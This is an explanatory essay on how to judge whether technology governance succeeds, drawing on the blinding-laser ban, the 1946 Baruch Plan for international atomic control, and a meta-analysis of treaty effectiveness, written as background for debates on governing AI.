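# How often powerful technologies have been governed successfully, and what failed attempts such as the 1946 Baruch Plan show

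## What counts as successful governance of a technology

Technology governance is the set of rules, agreements, institutions and norms that people use to try to steer how a technology develops, where it spreads and what its owners do with it. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines it as the exercise of political, economic and administrative authority over technology in a society. Both a treaty against poison gas and a safety rule for airlines are examples.

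Writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) often claim that governments have hardly ever clearly succeeded in controlling a powerful technology, and that the boldest attempt, the Baruch Plan of 1946 for an international authority over atomic energy, failed. They use this history as a forecast, because a treaty to restrain AI looks much less likely to succeed if governments have never controlled such a technology than if they have done so fairly often.

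Optimists and pessimists about governing technology both cite the historical record. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a precedent for regulating technology, as Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, finds that researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan. The blogger Signore Galilei, in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), concludes from the same episode that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, looks beyond nuclear technology to the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Some of these people disagree about history, but others may disagree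 only about what "success" means.

### The main forms

Much of the record concerns weapons, where governance usually means arms control, that is, agreed or tacit limits between states on developing, making, holding, deploying or using a weapon. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre) sorts these limits by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) sorts the governance of technology in general in a similar way, and also by whether professional bodies, states or international organisations enforce it. Together the two papers cover six forms of governance that matter here.

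- A ban on use leaves states free to own a weapon but forbids them to fire it, as the 1925 Geneva Protocol did for poison gas.
- A ban on possession also forbids making and stockpiling. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines is an example.
- A numerical limit allows the weapon and caps the quantity, as the New START treaty did for American and Russian strategic nuclear arms.
- Non-proliferation means keeping more states or groups from acquiring what some already have. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the model.
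- Licensing lets people use a technology once they meet a standard. The United States, for instance, bars foreign airlines that fall short of its safety standards from flying in.
- Scientists' self-regulation relies on the profession itself. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on safety measures for experiments that splice DNA.

Success is harder to observe when an agreement bans possessing a weapon than when it bans using it, because an army can hide a stockpile more easily than the casualties from an attack. Possession bans therefore depend much more on verification, which means checking whether the parties keep an agreement, through inspection, required reporting or a state's own intelligence services.

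### Five tests

A governance effort is a clear success if it passes five tests. Each test excludes a kind of false success that the other four do not.

1. It met its aim. This sounds trivial until one asks whose aim. The scientists at Asilomar wanted their research to continue within safe limits, and it did. Emery‑Xu and colleagues nonetheless hold later misuse against the Asilomar approach, including gene-edited babies.

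2. Governance caused the result. States will keep a treaty against a weapon that nobody wants, and the treaty will have changed nothing. The test requires some idea of what would have happened otherwise, which makes it the hardest of the five to apply.

3. The actors that matter complied. A hundred signatures from states without the weapon are worth less than one from a state that makes it. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, in a passage that the think tank CNAS quotes in its work on arms control, argues that one could hardly call a ban successful if the states producing or using the weapon stayed out. The landmine treaty has this trouble: the United States, Russia and China never joined.

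4. It lasted. Some agreements work for years and then collapse when technology or politics shifts. Whether fifteen good years count as a success depends on whether the danger was temporary too.

5. Its costs were acceptable. Costs include the benefits that people give up, the price of inspection, and military secrets that inspectors might carry home. Without this test, smashing every reactor in the world would count as excellent nuclear governance.

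The first and third tests can give different results. An international protocol restricts incendiary weapons, but it defines them as munitions "primarily designed" to set fires and burn people. White phosphorus can burn people to the bone, yet the protocol does not cover white phosphorus shells because armies use them mainly for smoke and illumination. Human Rights Watch's *White Phosphorus* (2026) documents 23 verified incidents in which Israeli forces used such munitions in southern Lebanon between March and May 2026. The organisation considers bursting them over populated areas a violation of the general law of war, but an army that does so can still comply fully with the protocol.

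### How the count changes

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, use a looser standard. They call arms control successful when it limits states' development of a weapon, the quantity they produce, or how their forces deploy or use it. They treat success as a matter of degree, noting that most agreements are violated at least occasionally. They see no reason to reject a partly successful agreement, since it can still spare soldiers and civilians.

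By that standard the list is respectable. It includes the bans on chemical and on biological weapons, the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, and the ban on blinding lasers. It also includes, for as long as they held, the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and the 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. Now tighten it. Require that nobody has broken the rule, and the chemical, biological and nuclear entries all go, since Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge violators for each. Require that the agreement still stands, and both missile treaties go. Of six successes one remains, the laser ban, and that is before anyone has asked about cause or cost. (The treaties that keep nuclear weapons off the seabed and out of orbit might survive this far as well. Whether any state badly wanted to put them there is another matter.)

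Requiring zero violations is surely too strict, because laws against murder would then count as failures. But if some violations are tolerable, somebody has to decide how many and by whom, and much of the disagreement about the historical record is over that decision.

The loose standard also has a weakness, because it sets no minimum time that restraint must last. Britain and Germany both held back from bombing each other's cities at the start of the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake, Britain responded by bombing Berlin, and the Blitz followed. State behaviour did differ for those first months, but Scharre and Lamberth class the limits on city bombing as a failure because the restraint did not last. They are therefore also applying an unstated test of durability.

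The count also depends on which technologies are considered powerful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the Montreal Protocol, the agreement against ozone-depleting chemicals, as a case of successful cooperation, but a count limited to weapons would exclude it.

### Blinding lasers, test by test

The ban on blinding lasers still counts as a success under the stricter definition. It is the fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols for different weapons. Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which campaigned for the ban, recounts its history in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. In the spring of 1995, the Chinese firm Norinco was marketing a portable laser at an arms fair with the promise that it would "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to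 buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. States adopted the protocol that October.

The sponsors achieved only part of their aim. The ICRC had proposed a flat prohibition on blinding as a method of warfare. The final text covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently, and exempts lasers aimed at optical equipment. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but the idea lapsed after four objected that it would need verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, reported campaigners' complaint that the exemption for optics left almost nothing regulated. Still, the mass blinding of soldiers that the ICRC feared has not happened.

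Compliance with the ban on permanently blinding lasers looks excellent. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof 2015) reported that no party had ever violated the ban and no state had ever used such a laser in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* states that nobody ever produced the weapons, even outside the treaty. That is a little too strong, because Doswald-Beck mentions a blinding laser that Britain put on warships in the early 1980s, and Arkin reports that American prototypes went to the Gulf War, though nobody used them there. Compliance is also easy, because the protocol has no provisions for verification and does not prevent development or stockpiling, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

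The timing suggests that the ban caused the restraint, at least in the American programme. In January 1995 the United States was the only country at the preparatory talks to oppose a protocol. In May Human Rights Watch exposed ten American laser projects, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary. On 1 September the Pentagon reversed its policy. In October it cancelled the rifle-mounted laser, a programme that Arkin says it had expected to reach $250 million, and its spokesman said it wanted to stop a dangerous weapon from spreading. Norinco seems to have withdrawn its product too. There is little reason to think any of this would have happened that autumn without the campaign; a Swedish attempt to get a ban in 1988 had failed, according to a legal memorandum in the ICRC's casebook.

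However, Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. If he was right, the ban faced little real opposition. Arkin's own account gives some reason to doubt him, because by 1992 the Army, the Marine Corps and the special forces had all drawn up requirements for small laser systems. Most likely, some officers wanted these weapons but few wanted them very much. If so, the decision to cancel the laser was already close, and the campaign for the ban tipped it. The ban's text would arguably have allowed the laser as a weapon against optics.

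The protocol has lasted 31 years but may come under new pressure, because some militaries now deploy laser weapons against drones, as Chapple reports in *Magic Bullet?*. A laser built to burn a drone falls outside the ban because it is not designed to blind anyone. But its use still puts more powerful beams on battlefields, where they could hit the eyes of people looking up.

Successful governance should also limit what states have to give up, and the ban on blinding lasers demanded almost too little. States kept their rangefinders, target designators and "dazzlers", which blind a person temporarily and which, Crootof argues, can often do the same military job. Human Rights Watch interviewed people deep inside the American programmes and concluded that the banned weapons had very limited military usefulness. When Britain complained that one draft would force it to restrict ordinary lasers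 and make other weapons less accurate, negotiators rewrote it, and the final wording requires only "feasible precautions". The main objection to what the ban demands is more abstract. A critic at Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that rules against particular technologies become outdated, since advances in treating blindness could undercut the reason for this one.

So the laser ban counts as a success, with some doubt about whether it caused the outcome and how much of the original aim survived the drafting. It is weak evidence that states would give up something they badly want, because these states gave up so little. Narrowing the ban made it easy to obey but also reduced what it achieved. Anyone who cites it as a precedent for AI has to argue that states would give up similarly little under the AI restriction in question.

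### Three claims that sound like one

"Successful governance is rare" can mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that successful governance is rare can mean that attempts are rare. Scharre and Lamberth say this of arms control, which they call the exception rather than the rule, because states usually compete in weapons with no formal or tacit agreement to limit them. The claim can also mean that few attempts succeed, which is a statement about a failure rate and requires a list of attempts. Or it can mean that few attempts are unambiguous successes that pass all five tests. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, makes part of this distinction when it separates past success in getting governance started from the success of particular tools once in place.

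People can agree on the facts and still report very different success rates. Suppose, as an invented example, that governments try to control 10 of 100 powerful technologies, 6 of the 10 attempts change behaviour, and 1 passes every test. It would be true to report one clear success in a hundred technologies, or to report that governance works more often than not when governments try it.

The practical advice also differs. If governments have rarely tried, the remedy may be to try more often. If most attempts fail, trying harder may be a waste, and if only clean successes are rare, governments should plan for partial ones. Governments probably attempt control where they expect to give up little, as with lasers, so the success rate among past attempts will overstate the odds for a hard case. Emery‑Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful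 military technology that had no ready substitute. The laser ban is not a counterexample, because armies had the dazzler as a substitute.

People who have studied the record hold three broad views. The first is that success is rare and will stay rare, because states do not give up technologies that confer decisive advantages. The second is that restraint is more common than it looks, because a weapon that nobody built is easy to overlook. Restraint here means deciding not to develop or deploy a feasible technology despite expecting substantial gain from it. The third is that success depends on conditions that can be identified beforehand, so the average success rate across all technologies is of little use in judging any particular one.

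## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international authority had taken charge of the world's uranium and of every plant that could make the explosive for a bomb. People at the time called this arrangement international control. The plan never took effect, so it is good evidence about whether rival states will agree to international control, but much poorer evidence about whether such control would have worked.

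### From Bohr's appeal to the Moscow agreement

During the war, few officials knew about the bomb project, and fewer thought about what should come after it. Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, was an exception. He discussed "after-war control" with President Roosevelt as early as October 1941, according to *First Steps Toward International Control*, a history from the US Energy Department's OSTI.

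The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted to act before anybody had a working bomb. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and suggested to both that the United States tell the Soviet Union about the project and open negotiations. In a memorandum prepared for Roosevelt that July, Bohr warned of an arms race after the war and asked for a complete exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some "guarantee of common security" (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). He left out nearly everything a negotiator would need, such as who would check what, in which order, and what would happen to existing plants and weapons.

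In September 1944, Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials. They proposed to share the science with every country, keep manufacturing and military details secret, and have an international organisation carry out inspections. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, reports that General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought in 1945 that the Soviet Union would more likely need twenty years. Conant called that figure "highly unsafe".

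Five weeks after Hiroshima, Stimson took the matter to President Truman. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) he recalled that the two had already talked about whether Americans could safely share the bomb with Russia "while she was still a police state". He still saw the difficulty, but he proposed action on control all the same. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, quotes the Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis on Stimson's reasoning: nobody can hide a fact of nature, and trying to hide this one would only encourage the Soviets to build a bomb in secret. (They were already building one, with the help of spies at Los Alamos.)

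In November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada issued a joint declaration on atomic energy. They offered to share basic science with any nation that would do the same. They withheld industrial know-how until someone devised enforceable safeguards, because countries could use much of it to make bombs. They also asked the new United Nations to set up a commission on the problem.

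Bush proposed a sequence of steps that month in a memorandum to Secretary of State James Byrnes. Zaidi and Dafoe regard it as the first proposal to emphasise stages, with the United States giving up its weapons at the end.

1. The United Nations would create an agency to spread scientific information, and scientists would have free access to basic research.
2. It would then build an inspection system, while countries gradually exchanged information about raw materials and plants. The most practical and most secret know-how would come last.
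3. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

This order suited the United States, because it would keep its bombs until inspectors were already at work. State Department officials then loosened the order so that one stage could begin before the previous one had finished. Byrnes took their version to a conference in Moscow in December. He had earlier been a hawk on the bomb, but had found that possessing it did not help him bargain with the Soviets.

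In the Moscow agreement, which the American, British and Soviet governments published on 27 December, the Soviets accepted that the new commission would work by stages, as the Americans wanted. In exchange, the Western governments accepted that the commission would answer to the UN Security Council on matters of security. The Soviet Union, like the other four permanent members, had a veto in the Council, so the agreement gave it a veto over the commission's recommendations on those matters.

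The UN General Assembly created the Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote. In its resolution, *Establishment of the UN Atomic Energy Commission* (1946), the Assembly asked the commission for proposals on exchanging scientific information, confining atomic energy to peaceful purposes, eliminating atomic weapons, and safeguarding against cheating. According to *Atomic Energy Commission* (1947), a summary of the commission's first year, its members were the states on the Security Council plus Canada.

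### Why inspection alone would not do

American officials expected the other members to look to the US delegate for a plan. Byrnes had appointed a committee that January under Dean Acheson, his deputy, with Bush, Conant and Groves among its members. The committee gave the drafting to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power and development agency, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bomb, supplied most of the physics. The other three were executives from a telephone company, a chemical firm and General Electric.

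They worked on almost nothing else for more than seven weeks, toured the bomb plants, and finished in mid-March. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) presented *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, as "a place to begin" and expected other nations to help write the final plan.

In 1946 the consultants unanimously rejected the obvious plan, a treaty that would have banned atomic bombs, let every country develop atomic power, and sent inspectors to check for cheating. They had started from that idea themselves, and their reasons for rejecting it build on one another.

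The Acheson-Lilienthal Report started from the premise that atomic energy is unusually dual-use. Producing power and producing bombs involve most of the same steps, with the same ore, the same refineries and much the same reactors. Because the machinery is legal, an inspector cannot detect a weapons program just by looking at it, and has to work out what the owners intend to do with the product.

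Proper inspection would take a very large staff. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, a factory that concentrates uranium-235, the explosive form of the metal. The inspectors would question people of every rank as well as read the meters. They would also need to know where the country's scientists, and probably its students, were working. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

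The consultants also feared that a force whose only job was to detect bad faith would put off suitable recruits and attract the sort of men who had joined the Prohibition squads. Its knowledge would fall behind too, because atomic technology was changing fast and inspectors who never built anything themselves might fail to recognise a new kind of factory.

Worst of all, a government that suspected its neighbour of a secret bomb project would have a strong reason to start its own. The consultants argued that no amount of technical ingenuity could make inspection a sufficient safeguard as long as rival states ran plants they could convert to make bombs.

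The consultants' solution was to outlaw national uranium mining and plutonium production, whatever their purpose. Under a ban on bombs alone, a national uranium mine would be legal, and inspectors would have to trace the ore to find out where it went. Under the consultants' plan, only the international authority could mine uranium or run reactors that made plutonium, the other bomb material, so a national mine or reactor of this kind would be a violation as soon as it opened. Nobody would have to prove a motive, and the warning would come years before a country had a bomb.

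This works only if there are few places to watch, and in 1946 there seemed to be few. Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a somewhat more common metal, could also yield an explosive, but only if uranium was used too. Geologists had told the consultants that rich uranium deposits occurred only under very special conditions. But prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it, as Wu notes.

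The plan also left open the problem of hidden sites. The consultants judged that a programme large enough to matter, from mine to bomb, was too vast to conceal. The one example available gave mixed evidence, since the public had heard nothing of the enormous American project until Hiroshima, but Soviet spies had. For suspicious places where the authority had no right of entry, the consultants suggested that it might put its case to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the country concerned to grant access. They admitted that this raised many unanswered questions.

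### What the authority would own

The consultants called their international body the Atomic Development Authority. They divided all atomic activities into dangerous ones, which only the Authority could carry out, and safe ones, which it would license or leave to others.

- The Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would do the mining and refining, hold the stocks, and keep surveying the world for new deposits.
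- It would own and run the plants that separate uranium-235 and the reactors that make plutonium, including the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford.
- It alone would do research on atomic explosives. This sounds perverse for a peace agency, but the consultants wanted it to learn of any new route to a bomb before a cheat did.
- Countries and companies could build small research reactors, reactors for medical and industrial isotopes and, after some years, power stations. They would submit designs for approval and lease their fuel from the Authority, whose engineers would visit as advisers and see what was going on.

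The last group was substantial. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a licensed power station would require about one kilowatt from the Authority's own reactors, which would make the fuel. About half the world's atomic power could therefore stay in national or private hands.

The Authority would have no significant army to stop a country from seizing the plants on its soil. The consultants therefore proposed a "strategic balance," in which the Authority would spread its mines, plants and stockpiles among nations. If one country seized the facilities inside its borders, others would have similar facilities inside theirs and could respond. Any UN guards at the facilities would be only a token force.

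The balance was a safeguard in case the plan collapsed, but it would put plants capable of making bomb material into countries that had none. The consultants accepted this because they did not believe the American monopoly could last, and they expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years regardless of what anyone did. They also pointed out that every such plant in 1946 was in the United States, so other countries could either rely on American good intentions or start secret projects of their own.

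The consultants were least willing to write about the transition from the American monopoly to a balance among nations. They thought that a timetable would imply distrust of other countries and that negotiators should settle it. According to Wu, Acheson's committee insisted that they address the transition. Bush observed that the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept its large armies, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. By April 1946 the US Army had discharged nearly seven million people. Acheson wanted each phase to show whether other countries were acting in good faith before the next one began.

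The consultants unhappily gave way and kept the new section general. They specified only that control of raw materials had to come first, because nothing else would work without it. The United States could keep making bombs during the talks and even after the Authority began operating, but would have to stop at some later point to be set by negotiation.

The United States would also disclose its secrets in stages. Delegates at the United Nations needed enough theory to judge the proposals, the Authority would need industrial know-how when it took over production, and bomb design could be withheld until the end. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year effort to build a bomb by as much as a year.

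### Denatured fuel

The case for letting countries run their own power stations rested largely on a technical claim that did not hold up well. The consultants believed that the Authority could "denature" its fuel before leasing it out, which meant mixing the uranium-235 or plutonium with another isotope, a variant of the same element with the same chemical properties. The mixture would still run a reactor but would not readily explode, and ordinary chemistry could not separate it. They estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one power reactor would need two or three years to turn it into a small number of bombs, but warned that future inventions might change this.

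The public thought denaturing was safer than it was, and within two weeks of the report's publication Groves had convened a group of project scientists to correct that impression. Their statement, signed by Oppenheimer and eleven others, appeared in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release of 9 April. They thought a country would need one to three years to build a plant to purify the fuel and then process enough for a significant number of bombs. A country that already had such a plant might need only months. For some materials, denaturing would only make the bombs weaker. The scientists still expected denaturing to play "a helpful part", but only within the wider system of controls.

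Later writers are harsher. Wu observed in 1972 that nobody had demonstrated the principle in practice after 25 years, and Zaidi and Dafoe state that it is technically impossible to make fuel unusable for dangerous purposes in this way. That may be slightly unfair to the April statement, which promised only a delay. But the consultants had relied on that delay for part of their distinction between safe and dangerous reactors. Without it, the Authority would have had to run far more of the power stations itself or inspect them far more closely, and the plan was meant to avoid close inspection of national plants.

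### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties, to present the plan. Congress was nervous about atomic secrets, especially after the exposure of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that winter, but it trusted Baruch. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing once he had assured the committee in writing that he would disclose nothing without safeguards. Baruch was unhappy that the consultants' report had been published, because it could make him a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he began revising it.

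Baruch addressed the Atomic Energy Commission at its opening session on 14 June 1946. His plan kept most of the consultants' structure, including the Authority and its power over dangerous activities. Zaidi and Dafoe call the revised plan more hawkish and more business-friendly, and they highlight the following changes.

- No country could use its Security Council veto on atomic matters, and so none could shield itself or a friend from punishment.
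- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. Barnard and colleagues had proposed clear warning signals and left other nations to decide what to do about them.
- The Authority would begin with a survey of raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union.
- Private companies could go on mining and refining uranium under the Authority's supervision.

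The survey was less new than this list suggests, since Barnard and colleagues had already called control of raw materials the Authority's "first job". Baruch's contribution was to insist on it. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the sequence gave the United States a hidden veto of its own, because the Soviets would reveal secret information at the start, while the Americans would give up little and could then abandon the process, losing little.

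The terms on mining changed partly because Fred Searls, a mining engineer on Baruch's team, doubted that any agency could manage all the world's sources of uranium, and because mining executives lobbied Baruch against international ownership. Baruch's deputy, John Hancock, preferred more inspection and less ownership. Acheson told Hancock that the Russians would not accept this, but Hancock disagreed, and they did not resolve the question. Baruch settled on the word "dominion" for the Authority's relation to uranium in the ground. The Authority would still own the uranium that the mines produced.

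Baruch's changes brought back some of the national activity and inspection that the consultants had tried to avoid. They also spelled out what would happen to a country that cheated, a subject the consultants had mostly left out.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with his own proposal. He barely mentioned Baruch's plan, except to reject any weakening of the veto. The table compares the two proposals, drawing on accounts by Wu and by Zaidi and Dafoe.

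| | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Control first. The Authority starts work with a survey of raw materials, and disarmament comes later. | Ban first. States sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons, and a system of supervision comes later. |
| Who disarms, and when | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock once the control system is in place. | The United States destroys its stock within three months of the treaty's taking effect. |
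| Inspection | The Authority controls dangerous plants and licenses and inspects the rest. Its staff may enter and leave every country freely. | A committee studies how to make sure that states comply. Gromyko gave no details. |
| Enforcement | Swift punishment for listed offences, with no veto. | Each state punishes violators under its own laws. The Security Council veto stays. |

The American and Soviet governments each asked the other to go first. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to admit surveyors while the United States still had its bombs, and Gromyko wanted those bombs destroyed before there was any agreement on how to check for new ones.

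The proposals also differed in how complete they were. Wu quotes the historian Joseph Nogee, who thought Gromyko's was not a plan at all because Soviet statements deliberately kept the form of control vague. The Soviets later offered periodic inspections of declared plants, but would not allow inspectors to be stationed there permanently. A majority of the Commission complained that the offer virtually ignored undeclared plants, where any cheating would presumably take place.

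### The negotiations and the vote

The Commission split into committees, and the main one soon deadlocked. In July Gromyko told its members that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts", and that the proposed inspections were incompatible with state sovereignty. At about the same time, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which barred American officials from exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

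When political negotiations reached a deadlock, the delegates turned to a committee of scientists, who agreed to set political questions aside. In the autumn, the committee reported that it had found no scientific reason to think effective control was technologically impossible. However, most of its information came from American publications, and the Soviet member considered that information incomplete, so he called the conclusions "hypothetical and conditional."

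The Commission had decided in November to send the Security Council a report by the end of the year, and the Americans wanted a vote on it. Australian diplomats described the final meeting in a cable home, *Australian delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs*. Poland stalled by suggesting ways the members might still reach unanimity. The Australians proposed that the two opponents abstain and mark the passages they disliked. After lunch the United States pressed for a vote.

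On 30 December 1946, the U.N. Atomic Energy Commission adopted the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, "U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0", *New York Herald Tribune*, 1946).

The records show that the Atomic Energy Commission held the vote, although Zaidi and Dafoe's overview places it in the Security Council. The Commission's chairman sent the report to the Council in a letter dated 31 December 1946, the day after the vote, and the Council had it on its agenda that February, according to the official record of the Council's 14 February session, *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947).

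The abstentions did not stop the report from passing in the Commission. Zaidi and Dafoe note that people understood them as effectively a veto, since the Soviet Union could stop any plan once it reached the Security Council. The formal veto came eighteen months later.

The ten had approved principles rather than a finished treaty. These principles, based largely on the American proposals, included unhindered access for inspectors throughout every member's territory and, at Baruch's insistence, a ban on vetoing punishments. They did not require the agency to own mines or ore still in the ground. The Commission itself described the safeguards for each kind of plant as only the elements of a plan.

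Baruch and his team resigned after the vote. The Council debated the report without agreement and in March 1947 sent the matter back to the Commission. The Soviets proposed twelve amendments, which the Commission did not accept. In September the Commission produced a second report, which included rules on when inspectors would need a warrant. Ten members again approved, but this time the Soviet Union voted against. In its third report, in May 1948, the Commission announced an impasse.

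That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving all three reports. The General Assembly backed the majority plan in the autumn by 40 votes to 6 with 4 abstentions, but the vote was not binding. The Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949.

### What followed

Neither side slowed its bomb programme while the diplomats met. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. Bush and Conant's forecast of four years, made in September 1944, was about a year too short, and Groves's forecast of twenty years was about sixteen years too long.

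The world's stock of warheads grew faster in absolute numbers after the talks than during them. Zaidi and Dafoe give fewer than 20 in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. By those round figures, the stock doubled about every eighteen months through the 1950s. The United States also tested a hydrogen bomb, far more powerful than the bombs of 1945, in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in November 1955, by Zaidi and Dafoe's dating. Britain had tested an atomic bomb by then, and France did so in 1960 and China in 1964. By the mid-1980s, according to Summerscales, the arms race had produced well over 50,000 nuclear weapons.

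President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953 as part of Atoms for Peace, a programme that offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they promised not to build weapons. He left disarmament as a distant aim. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a reduced version of the Authority, opened in 1957 and later became the inspectorate for efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

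Summerscales calls the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a weaker version of the Atomic Development Authority proposed in the Baruch Plan. The Authority would have owned the world's nuclear materials and distributed them, whereas the IAEA mainly regulates and oversees what states own. He considers the smaller role more realistic, partly because uranium had turned out to be too plentiful for anyone to control every mine.

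The consultants had also imagined inspectors who were primarily researchers and would notice cheating because they worked at the forefront of the field. Wu found that by 1972 the IAEA's inspectors were specialists in checking nuclear materials and paid more attention to fuel processing than to mines. States ran the plants and outsiders checked them, an arrangement close to the one Barnard and colleagues had rejected at the outset.

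## The view that success is rare and will stay rare

The failure of the 1946 talks cannot by itself establish that success is rare, so people who hold this view cite counts of many treaties and argue that the future will resemble the past. They accept that treaties sometimes work. The strongest version of their claim is that governance works where states have to give up little and fails where a technology gives its owner a decisive advantage. The success of the ban on blinding lasers fits that claim about as well as the failure of the Baruch Plan does.

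### Evaluations of treaties in general

The largest count uses a method from medicine, where researchers collect every study of a treatment and average the results. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues applied it to treaties. They screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to pool, co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Those studies supplied 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

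Treaties consistently did what their drafters intended only in trade and finance. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. A few treaties may have done harm. Studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

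The team also compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency, and enforcement (penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion). Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties in those other fields are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" without enforcement.

This is good evidence for a pessimist. Nobody picked the 53 treaties to make a point about technology, and the pattern is the one a pessimist would predict, because states usually profit from keeping a trade treaty. (Even the trade result has its doubters. Economists have argued since 2004 over whether the world trade system increases trade at all.)

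The review is much weaker evidence about technology. Twenty of the treaties concern trade and finance, five concern the environment, and 28 cover all the other fields together. None of the fourteen treaties named in the review's summary and the news coverage, including Yun's *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*, limits a weapon. The closest to technology governance are the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and a protocol on nitrogen oxides. The review also excluded treaties between only two countries, such as New START.

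The selection makes more sense given the project's original plan. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016) describes a review of how international law affects health and the conditions that shape it, including armed conflict. The review could include an arms treaty only if someone had measured the treaty's effect on such an outcome, and researchers have little to measure when a treaty keeps states from ever building a weapon.

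An average near zero can also hide large effects. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that one study of the Convention Against Torture found governments were less likely to torture a year after signing, while another found that signing made torture more likely. Averaging the two would suggest that the treaty had no effect, which neither study found. Poirier and Hoffman themselves write that many treaties have "either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", and a treaty that has been insufficiently studied may have worked.

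The choice of measure also matters. The 2016 plan was to express each result as a standardised mean difference, which measures the size of an effect, but the team converted results to Z-statistics instead. A Z-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. It measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, so a large effect on a rare event can score low. Suppose a treaty halves the yearly risk of war from 2% to 1%. With 500 country-years of data under the treaty and 500 without it, researchers would expect five wars under the treaty and ten without it. The Z-statistic would be about 1.3, below the usual significance threshold of about 2, so researchers would report no significant effect even though the treaty had prevented half the wars. Pooling results helps only if there are many similar treaties.

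The finding about enforcement rests on very few cases. According to Down To Earth, nine of the twenty trade and finance treaties had enforcement clauses, as did two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. So outside trade and finance, the result depends on two environmental treaties, and the sample contained no security treaty with enforcement. Trade had enough treaties of both kinds for a fair comparison, and Poirier told Nautilus that enforcement made no difference there. Baruch may have been right to insist on sure punishment, but the sample has too few relevant treaties to show it.

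### Which states sign, and about what

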